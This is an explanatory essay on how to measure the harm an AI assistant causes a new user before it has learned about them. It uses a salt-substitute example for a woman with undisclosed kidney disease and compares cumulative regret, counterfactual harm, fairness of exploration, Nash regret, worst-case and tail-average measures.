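# How to measure the harm an assistant causes while it is still learning a new user

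## What is lost while an assistant does not yet know its user?

An AI assistant that serves one person over many requests can adapt to their tastes and circumstances. Before it has done so, it makes mistakes that it would not make later. Most of these matter little to the user, but some do harm, and anyone who wants to compare two assistants, or to set a rule for them, has to decide how to measure that harm. One measure adds up everything the user lost (cumulative regret). Another uses only the worst outcome. A third counts how often an outcome broke a preset limit (constraint violations). The three can rank the same assistants differently because they reflect different views about which losses matter.

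Suppose a woman with advanced kidney disease uses an assistant for the first time. She says her blood pressure is high and asks what to change in her diet, but doesn't mention her kidney disease. The assistant suggests replacing her table salt with a potassium-enriched substitute. This is reasonable advice for most people with high blood pressure, but it could be dangerous for her because her kidneys may not clear the extra potassium.

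For most people with her question, this is good advice. WHO's *Use of lower-sodium salt substitutes* (2025) reviewed 26 randomized trials with almost 35,000 adults. The substitutes lowered systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two readings) by 4.76 mmHg on average. They also lowered the rate of cardiovascular death by 23%, although the confidence interval just reaches "no effect". But the substitutes contain potassium. Healthy kidneys clear the excess, but damaged kidneys may not, and too much potassium in the blood (hyperkalaemia) can be dangerous. WHO therefore excludes people with kidney impairments from its recommendation.

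Nobody can say very precisely how dangerous the advice is for her, because all the trials excluded people whom extra potassium might hurt. The George Institute's *Use of lower-sodium salt substitutes* (2025), a summary for policy makers, gives only "a rationale for increased risk" in people with chronic kidney disease who consume too much of the product. It also reports that clinicians in Singapore consider the substitutes safe in early-stage disease and want late-stage patients to limit salt of every kind. Cappuccio (2025), in *Salt substitutes and misrepresentation of WHO recommendations*, insists on the order of WHO's advice: eat less salt first, then replace whatever table salt remains. Eating less salt is good advice for this woman, but using a substitute could harm her.

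She could have mentioned her kidney disease, but many people in her position do not know they have it. According to CDC's *Chronic Kidney Disease in the United States* (2026), about 14% of American adults have the disease, as do 21% of those with high blood pressure, and 87% of the adults who have it do not know. If the same share of people with both conditions were unaware, about 18 in 100 people with high blood pressure would have kidney disease without knowing it. The estimates rest on a single measurement per person, and CDC warns that they may be too high. Even if the true figure were 9 in 100, an assistant with millions of users would often serve people with this undisclosed condition.

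Personalization means changing what an assistant does for a person based on what it has learned about them. The cold start is the period when it has learned little or nothing. During that period, it has to treat the woman as a typical adult with high blood pressure, even though she is atypical in one important way. An assistant that knew her would have told her to cut down on all salt and ask her kidney doctor. Her loss on this request is the difference between how she fares on the advice she got and how she would have fared on the better advice.

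The assistant sees only one side of that gap. It may hear how she got on with the salt substitute, but never how she would have got on with the other advice. Its records therefore never contain the loss itself, and anyone who wants to measure it has to estimate the outcome of the advice not given. Statisticians call a repeated choice in which only the chosen option's outcome is seen a bandit problem, after the gambler at a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") who finds out what a machine pays only by playing it.

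The gambler must also choose between playing the machine that has paid best so far and trying another that might pay better. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as accepting a possibly worse decision now to get information that will improve later ones. The salt advice may not have been exploration. Perhaps the assistant gave the answer that looked best for an average adult and was wrong about this one. It would have been exploration if the assistant had four diet tips that looked about equally good and rotated through them in the first weeks to find out which one she keeps up. Her potassium would rise either way, but her complaint would then be that the assistant was testing tips on her, not that it had guessed wrong.

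An assistant can also skip exploration and always give the answer that currently looks best. This "greedy" approach does badly in the worst case, but Raghavan and colleagues proved that it comes close to the best achievable results when the situations it meets are varied enough, because the variety then provides the exploration. Their result is about averages over many rounds, so it offers little protection to the first user with bad kidneys.

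### Harm and missed benefit

An assistant can cause a user a loss without harming her. Suppose the assistant had given the woman only vague advice, such as to eat sensibly and watch her salt. She would have done worse than with the best advice, which is a loss, but it would be odd to say that the assistant had harmed her. Most people judge harming someone differently from helping her less than one could have, though the difference is hard to define.

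Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the definition that most philosophers of harm use or argue against. An action harms a person if, on balance, she would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action, which whoever asks the question has to name. To compute the harm, one takes what actually happened and asks how the person would have fared under the default. If she would have fared better, the difference is the harm. If she would have fared worse, the harm is zero and the difference is a benefit. If this is uncertain, one averages over the possibilities. The expected gain from an action, compared with the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

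An example from Richens and colleagues shows why it is worth separating harm from benefit. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% survive. But half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 10% and its expected benefit is 40%. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 30% and no expected harm. The net benefit is 30 percentage points in both cases. Because the survival rates are the same, they can't be used to choose between the treatments, but Richens and colleagues point out that doctors prefer Treatment 1.

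Someone who shares the doctors' preference can give harm extra weight, and may lose little benefit by doing so. For the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues fitted a model to trial data and found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. This result comes from one drug and one statistical model, but it suggests that the distinction between harm and missed benefit can matter in practice.

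In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) compare the outcome with a default level of well-being rather than a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if she ends up below that level and the action, as opposed to some alternative, caused her to end up there rather than better off. One of their examples is a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, a waiter can expect a tip, so the default includes it and the diner has harmed him. In much of Europe, the same act with the same consequences would not count as harm.

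The two definitions can give quite different numbers. For the two treatments above, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate in *Quantifying Harm* that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%, where Richens and colleagues had 0% and 10%. The 16% arises because Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. A fifth of patients die under Treatment 1, and Treatment 2 would have cured four in five of them. The two groups disagree about whether that is harm or a missed benefit. Richens and colleagues object that a medicine that merely cures fewer people than its rival is normally called less effective, not harmful.

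To illustrate with the diet case, suppose the woman's health over the next few months is scored from 0 to 100. With the best advice for her, it would be 75. With no answer from the assistant, she would have gone on as before, at 60. The vague answer takes her to 65 and the salt substitute to 45. Her loss is therefore 10 with the vague answer and 30 with the substitute. The loss is the same whichever default is chosen, but the harm depends on that choice.

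| Default | Harm from the salt substitute (45) | Harm from the vague answer (65) |
|---|---|---|
| No answer from the assistant (60) | 15 | 0 |
| The standard tip for adults with high blood pressure (45) | 0 | 0 |
| Advice from a clinician who knows her case (75) | 30 | 10 |

With the first default, the substitute harms her and the vague answer does not, which is probably what most people would say. The last default is so demanding that every shortfall counts as a harm, and none as merely a missed benefit.

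The middle row is unreliable because, if the default is the standard tip, an assistant that gives everybody that tip can never count as harming anyone, even the people it does not fit. Beckers and colleagues raise this objection against default actions in general. If a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, no harm has occurred under the definition. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case and avoid this result by choosing "no treatment" as the default, and one can do the same for the diet advice. But the definition does not require that choice, and a company that reports on the harm done by its own assistant has an obvious reason to choose otherwise. It could even describe its choice as "following WHO". That would be a mistake, because WHO's recommendation does not cover this woman, and the assistant seemed to follow it only because it did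 not know enough about her.

Comparing with "no answer" can also miss harm. Suppose that, without the assistant, she would have read the same tip in a magazine the next morning. Then she would have been no better off, so on the simple comparison the assistant did her no harm. Philosophers call this the problem of preemption, and both groups have a way around it. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the magazine did not actually persuade her. Richens and colleagues can count only the direct effect of the advice and leave out its effect on what she read later. Without some such correction, we would miss much of the harm done by a system whose users have plenty of other sources of bad advice.

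### Learning at the user's risk

So far the woman's case is one of bad advice about diet, a problem older than assistants. But when the assistant is also learning from her, she runs a risk partly so that the system can gather information, and she may not know this.

In the 2016 workshop paper *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues examined autonomous experimentation, in which systems run experiments on their users without a researcher designing each one. They saw the matter as urgent because such techniques were reaching services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. They also asked how well common mitigations would work. The organizers of the *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* similarly argued that even tests meant only to improve a technical system are increasingly experiments on humans, because they systematically vary what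 users experience.

In the slides for their talk, Bird and colleagues list three principles familiar from research on human subjects: respect for persons, which they gloss as protecting users' autonomy; beneficence, or minimizing the risk to users; and justice, a fair distribution of that risk. In the diet case, an assistant can meet one of these principles and still fall short on another. The woman asked for advice and agreed, at most, to terms of service, so rotating tips to see which one she keeps up is a problem of respect even if all four tips are harmless. A system can also keep the risk small, as beneficence requires, but leave all of it with a few people, which is a problem of justice.

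It matters who benefits from what the assistant learns. If the assistant uses it only to serve this woman better, she bears the harm in the first weeks and benefits later. Many people would accept that trade, provided they could recover from the early harm. If the developer pools the results, she bears the harm and strangers benefit. Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration in these terms, as a burden that future users impose on the present one. They also show that the presence of a large group can affect how well a system serves a small one. In a stylized example suggested by driving directions, the majority's data make a standard algorithm much worse for the minority. In a slight variation, the same data make it much better, and no algorithm can achieve the better result in both cases. More data about typical adults with high blood pressure therefore does not necessarily help atypical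 ones.

This conflict is familiar in medicine. The survey *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) describes exploration in a trial as possibly sacrificing one person's well-being to benefit others, which is at odds with a doctor's obligation to treat each patient as well as possible. It adds that some subgroups may carry more of the burden than others.

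But a post from the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), a centre for health law at Harvard, defends experiments by companies because the alternative is to act on intuition. Intuition is often wrong, and people then suffer harm or miss out on gains for no good reason. An assistant that never tries anything new keeps exposing its users to whatever is wrong with its first guess.

This seems right as an argument against banning exploration. It is weaker as a defence of any particular experiment, because it relies on cases in which nobody knows which option is better. A kidney doctor could have said at once that the woman should avoid the potassium salt. The assistant lacked a fact about her, and letting her try the salt is a poor way to learn it.

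### Three assistants to compare

To see how the three measures differ, it helps to have a case so simple that nobody can dispute the facts. Three assistants, A, B and C, each serve the same new user for 100 requests. The loss on any request lies between 0, for the best possible response, and 100. The constraint is that no loss may exceed 10. (On this scale the vague answer about diet, with its loss of 10, just passes, and the salt substitute, with 30, does not.)

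Assistant A makes two mistakes, each causing the user a loss of 15. Assistant B makes four, with a loss of 12 each, and Assistant C makes one, with a loss of 40. All of these mistakes occur within the first 20 requests, and every other loss is zero, so the three assistants are equally good after the cold start.

| Assistant | Losses above zero | Total loss | Worst loss | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
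| A | 15, 15 | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| B | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 | 12 | 4 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1 |

Of the three, A has the lowest total loss, B has the smallest worst loss, and C has the fewest violations, and none of these is a near tie. B comes last on both total loss and number of violations. When C breaks the limit, it does so by 30 points, while each of B's four violations exceeds the limit by 2. A never comes last, so it could be called the compromise candidate, but only because of these particular numbers.

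B might be a cautious system that hedges in its early answers, which makes each of them a little worse than it could be. C might assume its user is typical, answer with full confidence from the start, and be right about the user every time but one. The woman with the kidney disease would have good reason to prefer B, but a user with nothing unusual to disclose might just find B tiresome.

The table lists losses, and a loss may be a harm or a missed benefit. Suppose that the default, meaning the result the user would have had without any answer, is 20 points short of the best result on each request. Then all the losses under A and B were missed benefits, and only C did harm, totaling 20 points. If the default is only 10 points short, the harms add up to 10 for A, 8 for B and 30 for C, so B has the lowest total. (Whether expected harms can simply be added up is in dispute, as Beckers and colleagues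 argue.) A has the lowest total only if the default is close to the best possible result. The standard mathematics of bandit problems sets the default at exactly the best result, since it compares every choice with the best one available.

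## What does cumulative regret measure, and what does it miss?

In the mathematics of bandit problems, every option has a mean reward: what a user would get from it on average, over many uses. Cumulative regret compares the mean of each option the assistant chose with the mean of the best one, and adds up the differences:

R_T = (μ* − μ_1) + (μ* − μ_2) + … + (μ* − μ_T)

Here T is the number of requests, μ* is the best mean, and μ_t is the mean of the option the assistant chose at request t. Slivkins (2021) explains in *Exploration and Persuasion* that the sum is called regret because it measures how much one regrets not having known the best option in advance.

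Because the formula uses means, luck doesn't affect the regret. The best tip adds no regret even if it happens to fail, and a poor tip adds the full difference in means even if it happens to work. This is a fair way to judge the assistant's choices, but it doesn't show what happened to the user.

### Trying two options and then committing

Suppose an assistant can answer a certain kind of question with either a short list or a worked example. A new user finds one style useful 70% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but the assistant does not know which is which. It could try each style m times and then use the more successful one for all remaining requests. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, call this well-known algorithm explore-then-commit.

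Its regret is easy to derive. During the trials, the assistant uses the worse style m times, and each use costs the gap between the two means, Δ = 0.2. After the trials, T − 2m requests remain. They cost nothing if the assistant committed to the better style, and Δ each if it committed to the worse one. If p is the chance of committing wrongly, then

R_T = mΔ + (T − 2m) × Δ × p

More trials raise the first term and lower the second, because they make p smaller. The table gives regret as the number of useful answers lost, assuming a coin flip settles ties.

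| Trials of each style | Chance of committing wrongly | Regret over 20 requests | Over 100 requests | Over 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.6 | 8.0 | 80 |
| 5 | 26% | 1.5 | 5.7 | 53 |
| 10 | 18% | 2.0 | 4.9 | 38 |
| 20 | 10% | – | 5.2 | 23 |

The right number of trials depends on how many requests the user makes. Over 100 requests, ten trials of each style is the best of these four choices. Over 1,000 requests, even twenty are too few. Over 20 requests, the plan hardly matters, because the best one in the table saves only half a useful answer compared with flipping a coin every time, which would lose 2.0.

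### How fast regret grows

The right m also depends on the gap, which the assistant does not know. Slivkins shows that an algorithm that fixes its trials in advance can only guarantee regret that grows like T^(2/3). An algorithm does better if it uses the results so far to choose when to stop the trials. His example alternates between the options until their confidence intervals (the ranges that probably contain their true means) no longer overlap.

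After n trials of each option, the uncertainty about its mean is roughly √(log T / n). This falls below the gap Δ between the options when n reaches about log T / Δ². Each trial of the worse option adds Δ to the regret, so the total is about log T / Δ. This estimate becomes very large when Δ is tiny, but the regret over T requests can never exceed ΔT. Regret is highest when Δ is about 1/√T. The assistant can then barely tell the options apart by the end, and its total regret is about √T. With K options, the worst-case regret grows as √(KT).

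No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Slivkins describes two situations that differ only in whether the second option is slightly better or slightly worse than the first. They look so alike that any algorithm must do badly in at least one of them. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) cites the known lower limit on regret for K options, which is about √(K/T) per request, or √(KT) over T requests. "Worst case" here means the worst possible situation, not the worst-off user.

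### Counting only the end result

Some researchers measure only simple regret, which is the expected loss on the last request. As *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) points out, a poor choice at any earlier step adds nothing to it. Assistants A, B and C from the previous section all have a simple regret of zero, because they make all their mistakes within the first 20 of 100 requests. A developer who tests an assistant only after it has got to know its user is measuring something close to simple regret, and will find nothing wrong with any of the three.

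The two goals also conflict. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the smaller the upper bound on an algorithm's cumulative regret, the larger the lower bound on its simple regret. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the relation as r ≥ exp(−C × R), where r is the simple regret, R the cumulative regret and C a positive constant. If R grows only like log T, r cannot shrink faster than some power of 1/T. An algorithm that tries all options equally often can make r shrink exponentially, but it keeps giving people the bad options until the end.

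A developer who tunes an assistant for its final performance therefore has a reason to experiment more on new users. Barman and colleagues give the example of a drug trial, where simple regret protects patients only after excluding "an initial set of test subjects".

### Twenty requests, a million users

With 10 options and 20 requests, √(KT) is about 14. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no assistant can lose more than 20, so a guarantee of 14 rules out very little. The actual bound is higher than 14, because these rates leave out constants and often logarithms. Even without these factors, the bound falls to a tenth of the possible loss only after 100 requests per option, or 1,000 requests here.

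The rate that depends on the gap is no more useful. For the two answer styles, log T / Δ is about 15 over 20 requests, but an assistant that used the worse style every time would lose only 4. A new user can therefore learn almost nothing about her first week from a proof that an algorithm has the best possible regret rate. This is not a fault of cumulative regret itself, which can be computed for a short history, as in the table above.

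The rates also assume that there is one truth to learn. Average loss per request then tends to zero, because the assistant learns that truth only once. A service with many users has a new truth to learn for each of them. If learning starts afresh each time, total loss grows in proportion to the number of users. Even under the best plan in the table, a million users making 20 requests each would lose 1.5 million useful answers in total.

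Knowledge from earlier users can change this, depending on how much the users have in common. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) compares the extremes for groups that learn at the same time. If the groups have no options in common, each has a regret of √(KT). If they share all options, and each option is equally good for everyone, the G groups can split the exploration and each has a regret of about √(KT/G), so with 100 groups a regret of 14 falls to 1.4.

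But personalization matters because different options suit different people. Suppose earlier users have shown that the short list is the better style for 90% of people and the worked example is better for the other 10%. The success rates are still 70% for the better style and 50% for the other. An assistant that gives everyone the short list loses nothing on the majority, but loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 useful answers on each of the others. That averages 0.4 per user, against 1.5 if it had tried both styles five times on everybody. Relying on earlier users therefore cuts cumulative regret by almost three quarters, but the total doesn't show that the loss for each person in the 10% has more than doubled.

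In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020) work out when other people's experience is enough. In their model, people give different weights to the features of an option, as diners do with noise or vegetarian dishes. A person who sees what others chose and how they fared can keep her regret from growing at all if the others tried every option often enough, her own weights are a small mixture of theirs, and she knows their weights. An assistant could have millions of earlier users, thousands of them with kidney disease, and still fail the woman from the diet example because it does not know which of them she resembles.

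Somebody also has to do the exploring, and users who explore only for their own benefit may not do enough of it. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) shows this in a model whose applications include people who use an AI repeatedly. Each user makes a fixed number of choices in a row, sees all earlier results, and explores only as far as it helps her own later choices. However large that fixed number is, the users can collectively give up on the better option, so on average regret grows in proportion to the number of users. This holds whether a user cares about the sum of her results, the best of them or the worst. For later users to get good service, some earlier ones therefore have to explore more than their own benefit would justify.

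### Repaid later, or paid for others

Cumulative regret is a total, so it stays the same when a loss moves from one request or person to another, or when forty losses of 1 replace a single loss of 40. Anyone who uses it as the only measure takes the utilitarian view that only the total matters. Barman and colleagues object that total welfare in a drug trial can be high even if the doctors showed little consideration for the first patients they tested the drugs on.

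Shifting a loss is easiest to accept when it stays within one person's life. Suppose a user will make 1,000 requests of the assistant that knows 90% of users are typical and 10% are not. If it never experiments, she has a 10% chance of losing 200 useful answers, for an expected loss of 20. If it tries each style 50 times and then commits, her expected loss is about 13. She has good reason to agree to the trials, even though she is probably typical and would then lose about ten useful answers without any benefit.

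The comparison reverses over 20 requests, where cumulative regret is 0.4 without experiments and 1.5 with five trials of each style. So the trials benefit the user only if she stays long enough. A user who leaves after the tenth request has gone through the trials without benefiting from them. Cumulative regret over all users may still fall if the developer uses her results to serve others.

Immorlica and colleagues mention that people may be "irrationally averse" to being singled out for exploration. "Irrationally" may be fair for the systems they have in mind, where following a recommendation is in each person's own interest, given what she knows. Where a service does not assure this, the aversion seems rational for anyone who will leave before benefiting from what is learned.

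### Who carries the cost

The harm from exploration can fall on a very small group of users. This happens in a driving example by Raghavan and colleagues, in which the majority's data can hurt a minority. Everyone has to cross one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge, and most of the minority can reach only the bottom one. One in twenty of the minority, or 1 in 400 of all users, can take either bridge, so a wrong recommendation can harm only them.

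The algorithm favours options it has little data on. When it serves everybody, it soon has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it sends the minority, who can take either bridge, over the bottom one to collect more. If the top bridge is faster, the minority's regret grows like √T. If the algorithm had served only the minority, it would have had more data on the bottom bridge and sent them over the top one, and their regret would have stayed constant.

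Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call this example "somewhat pathological" because the difference between the bridges depends on how long the system will run. They show that for a fixed pair of bridges and unlimited time, the majority can only help. That is correct, but the result does not cover the early period, when a user is new.

Baek and Farias give an example that does not depend on such a coincidence. Group A can use options 1 and 2, and group B can use options 1 and 3. Option 1 is the worst of the three and option 3 the best, but the system has to try option 1 to find this out. Each trial adds less regret in group A, because A's best alternative is worse than B's. The policy with the least regret therefore makes A do all the exploring, while B benefits from the results. Baek and Farias prove more generally that under any policy with the lowest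 possible long-run regret, the group whose best option is worse than every other group's gains nothing from sharing information with them.

Jung and colleagues show that the regret of someone who learns alone grows at least like log T, while a free rider's regret stops growing. In the basic setting, the free rider only needs to know how often the others chose each option, not what rewards they received. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (2025) notes that among individuals who use the same service repeatedly, some may explore more often than others and consequently receive lower rewards.

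Baek and Farias use bargaining theory to divide the cost more fairly. They first calculate what each group would lose if it had to learn alone. A group's gain is the amount by which sharing lowers that loss. The Nash bargaining solution then maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the gains. A logarithm rises steeply near zero, so a small increase for a group that has gained almost nothing can outweigh a larger increase for a group that has already gained a lot. If any group gains nothing, the sum is minus infinity.

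They tried this on records of about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between people. They fitted a model to the records, and the figures below are the long-run regrets it gives for three racial groups, in multiples of log T.

| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
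| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, group C gains 7.6 from sharing, while B gains 69.2. The bargaining solution raises C's gain to 24.6 and lowers B's to 49.4, reducing the total gain by 0.8%. With two age groups in place of the racial ones, the total gain falls by 6.1%. In artificial problems with random links between groups and options, the median loss was between 1.5% and 7.3% of the total gain, but in a deliberately lopsided design it was between a third and a half.

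Whether the policy with the lowest total regret harms group C depends on the default, as it did for the salt substitute. If the default is that C learns alone, the policy leaves C slightly better off, and C has only missed a benefit. By the same default, the algorithm harms the drivers it sends over the slower bridge, because they are worse off than they would have been without the majority.

### Giving weight to the badly served

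Barman and colleagues apply a similar idea to individuals. They replace the ordinary average of the rewards with the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product of the T expected rewards. Nash regret is the best available expected reward minus this geometric mean. As *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (2023) explains, the geometric mean is large only if the expected reward in every round is large enough.

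For assistants A, B and C, let the reward on each request be 100 minus the loss. Over 100 requests, the two kinds of regret are as follows.

| Assistant | Losses above zero | Average regret | Nash regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 15 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| B | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| C | 40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

C was clearly better than B on total loss, but the two are practically level on Nash regret because it gives large losses more weight. Nash regret uses a geometric mean, whose logarithm is an average of logarithms, so it is still based on a sum. In that sum, a loss of 12 counts as about 13, a loss of 40 as 51 and a loss of 80 as 161. A loss of 100, which leaves the user with nothing, counts as infinite.

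These weights depend on where the scale has its zero. If zero were 50 points below the best result instead of 100, C would be clearly last, with a Nash regret of 0.80 against 0.55 for B. The expected rewards also must not be negative, a condition that *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) calls necessary for defining such measures. If zero is the result the user would have had without the assistant, however, every harm is a negative number. Nash regret can give extra weight to people who benefit too little, but it cannot account for people the assistant leaves worse off unless zero is set lower.

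The order of the calculation also matters. Barman and colleagues first calculate each person's expected reward, then combine the expectations. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that this can hide what happens in any single run. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and a coin flip decides which of two users gets which. Each user's expected reward is 0.5, so the geometric mean of the expectations is 0.5. But in every run one user gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the geometric mean of their rewards is 0.

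Ghosh therefore takes the geometric mean over the run, then averages. Under this stricter measure, no algorithm that might try every option can guarantee vanishing regret if an option may be worth zero. He avoids this problem by assuming every option is worth at least some positive amount. One could also take the result as a reason not to try such an option on anybody.

Like the ordinary rates, the guarantees for Nash regret need long histories. The basic algorithm of Barman and colleagues starts by choosing purely at random. With 10 options and 20 requests, their formula gives a random phase of about 258 rounds. With 10 options, the phase fits within the history only when there are more than 10,000 requests. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) shows that a shorter random phase, whose length depends on the data, is enough when followed by a standard algorithm. Even so, the method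 still starts by giving people options at random, although it is meant to protect those who are served badly.

*Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* treats Nash regret as one case of a broader measure, which summarizes expected rewards across rounds using a generalized mean with power p. The mean is the ordinary average at p = 1 and the geometric mean, which Nash regret uses, at p = 0. Lowering p further gives more weight to the rounds with the lowest expected rewards, and in the limit only the worst round counts.

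### Adding up expected harms

Nash regret changes how much a large loss counts, but it doesn't account for who bears the loss, which Beckers and colleagues argue also matters. They compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. The sum of the expected harms is the same, but people find it especially troubling to single out one victim. Similarly, we would feel quite differently about a policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 if the victims all came from one poor minority than if they were picked at random.

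Another of their cases, from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, concerns the size of harms. Many people think that one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. But if harms are added up and a headache counts for anything, some number of headaches must outweigh the death. The same problem soon arises for an assistant with many users. Suppose that a safety question about kidney disease annoys each user, for a loss of 0.01, and prevents a loss of 30 for each person who would otherwise have followed the salt advice and come to harm. With a million users, asking the question reduces the total loss only if it protects more than 333 of them.

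Beckers and colleagues keep the sum but add a penalty whenever the average harm within a protected group exceeds the average for everybody by more than a set margin. Someone has to list the protected groups beforehand, and if every available policy would harm at least one of them disproportionately, policies are compared by the plain sum. The list is the difficult part for an assistant, because a developer could include people with undiagnosed kidney disease and still be unable to tell whether they bear more than their share of the harm.

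They also consider weighting the probabilities of harm the way people seem to. This describes people's reactions better than the plain sum does, but it is a doubtful guide to what one should do. By their account, many Americans drove instead of flying after the September 11, 2001, attacks because they overestimated the risk of another attack, and deaths rose significantly as a result.

The best defence of summing is that someone would choose it if she had to set the assistant's rules before finding out which user she would be. If she is equally likely to be any of them, her expected loss is the total divided by the number of users, so she does best with the lowest total. Any other rule leaves people worse off on average. In the warfarin study, group B gives up 19.8 so that A and C together can gain 18.9, a net loss of 0.9. A defender can also reply that the example of the death and the headaches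 seems to refute summing only because the scale gives death too small a number. If a severe injury is a thousand times as bad as an annoyance, its number should be a thousand times as large.

The reply about the scale is good, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks no number of headaches is enough to outweigh a serious harm. The argument from ignorance is weaker. A person who doesn't know which user she will be may still accept a higher expected loss to protect herself against the worst position. Real users are also not in that state of ignorance. The woman with kidney disease has it throughout her use of the assistant, and if the assistant's guesses fit typical people, the mistakes will keep falling on people like her. Cumulative regret would be the same if the mistakes fell on new people chosen by chance each time.

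## When should the worst outcome count rather than the total?

People who object that cumulative regret ignores who bears the losses may prefer to judge an assistant by its worst case. But "worst case" can mean the worst situation the assistant might face, the worst single answer it gives, or the user who loses most. An assistant can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

### Worst situation, worst answer, worst-off user

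Minimax regret scores each plan by the largest total regret it would have in any situation that might be the real one. The best plan is the one with the lowest score.

Suppose an assistant has to choose between short lists and worked examples for a new user with 20 requests. If it always gives short lists, its regret is 0 for a typical user and 4 for an atypical one. If it tries each style five times and then commits, its regret is about 1.5 for either user. Minimax regret compares the worst cases, 4 and about 1.5, so it favours the trials. Average regret per user favoured short lists for everybody because 90% of users were typical. Minimax regret doesn't depend on that percentage, so it would still favour the trials if 99.99% of users were typical.

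Ignoring probabilities makes sense when nobody knows them, but otherwise it can lead to odd choices. A case by the philosopher Frank Jackson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, helps to show this. Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe A, even though it is certainly not the best drug.

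The encyclopedia's numbers are 100 for a cure, 90 for relief and −100 for death. The largest possible regret is 10 with drug A and 200 with either of the others, so minimax regret favours A. Expected value does too, by 90 to 0. But suppose Jill learns that B is probably the cure. On these numbers, expected value favours B once its chance of killing the patient falls below 5%, which seems reckless for a skin complaint. Minimax regret favours A even if that chance is one in a billion, and a doctor who followed that rule could hardly prescribe anything.

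Minimax regret still adds up losses within each situation, so it doesn't show whether a user lost a little on many requests or a lot on one. The largest single loss, which was 15 for assistant A, 12 for B and 40 for C, helps distinguish these cases. But a user who loses 5 on each of 20 requests loses 100 in total, more than a user who loses 40 once, even though the largest single loss is smaller. Finding the user who lost the most requires adding up each person's losses before comparing people.

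The user who lost the most may not be the worst off. A healthy user could lose more from bad mortgage advice than the woman with kidney disease loses from the salt substitute, and still be much better off than she is. A measure based on losses alone leaves out how well off people were before they asked.

### The tail average

The largest loss among a million users depends on one person, and it tends to grow with the number of users even if the assistant stays the same. A steadier measure is the tail average, which is the average loss among the worst-affected cases, taken as a stated fraction of all cases. In finance it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

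Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 990 lose 1 and 10 lose 50. The mean loss is (990 × 1 + 10 × 50) / 1,000 = 1.49, but the average loss among the worst-affected 1% is 50. If a more cautious assistant made every user lose 2, both averages would be 2.

| Users included in the average | First assistant | Cautious assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 50 | 2 |
| Worst 5% | 10.8 | 2 |
| Worst 10% | 5.9 | 2 |
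| Worst 50% | 1.98 | 2 |
| Everyone | 1.49 | 2 |

The cautious assistant does better until the tail includes almost half of all users. If one of the ten users in the worst 1% had lost 95 instead of 50, the largest loss would have almost doubled, but the worst-1% average would have risen only to 54.5.

The result depends heavily on the fraction of users chosen. If one user in 1,000 lost 50 and everybody else lost 1, the worst-1% average would be only 5.9, because it would include nine people who lost 1. For a rare medical condition, 1% may be much too large. Losses outside the worst 1% don't count at all. If ten users lost 50 each, the other 990 could lose 49 each and the worst-1% average would still be 50.

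One can also take the tail over requests instead of users. Over the worst 1% of their 100 requests, A, B and C average 15, 12 and 40. Over the worst 5%, they average 6, 9.6 and 8, the same order as their totals, because the worst 5% includes all their mistakes.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

With all of these measures, the user can carry on after a bad answer and benefit from better ones, but some mistakes make that impossible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. They point out that most learning algorithms essentially try every kind of behaviour to see what works, which is acceptable only if no single mistake does too much harm.

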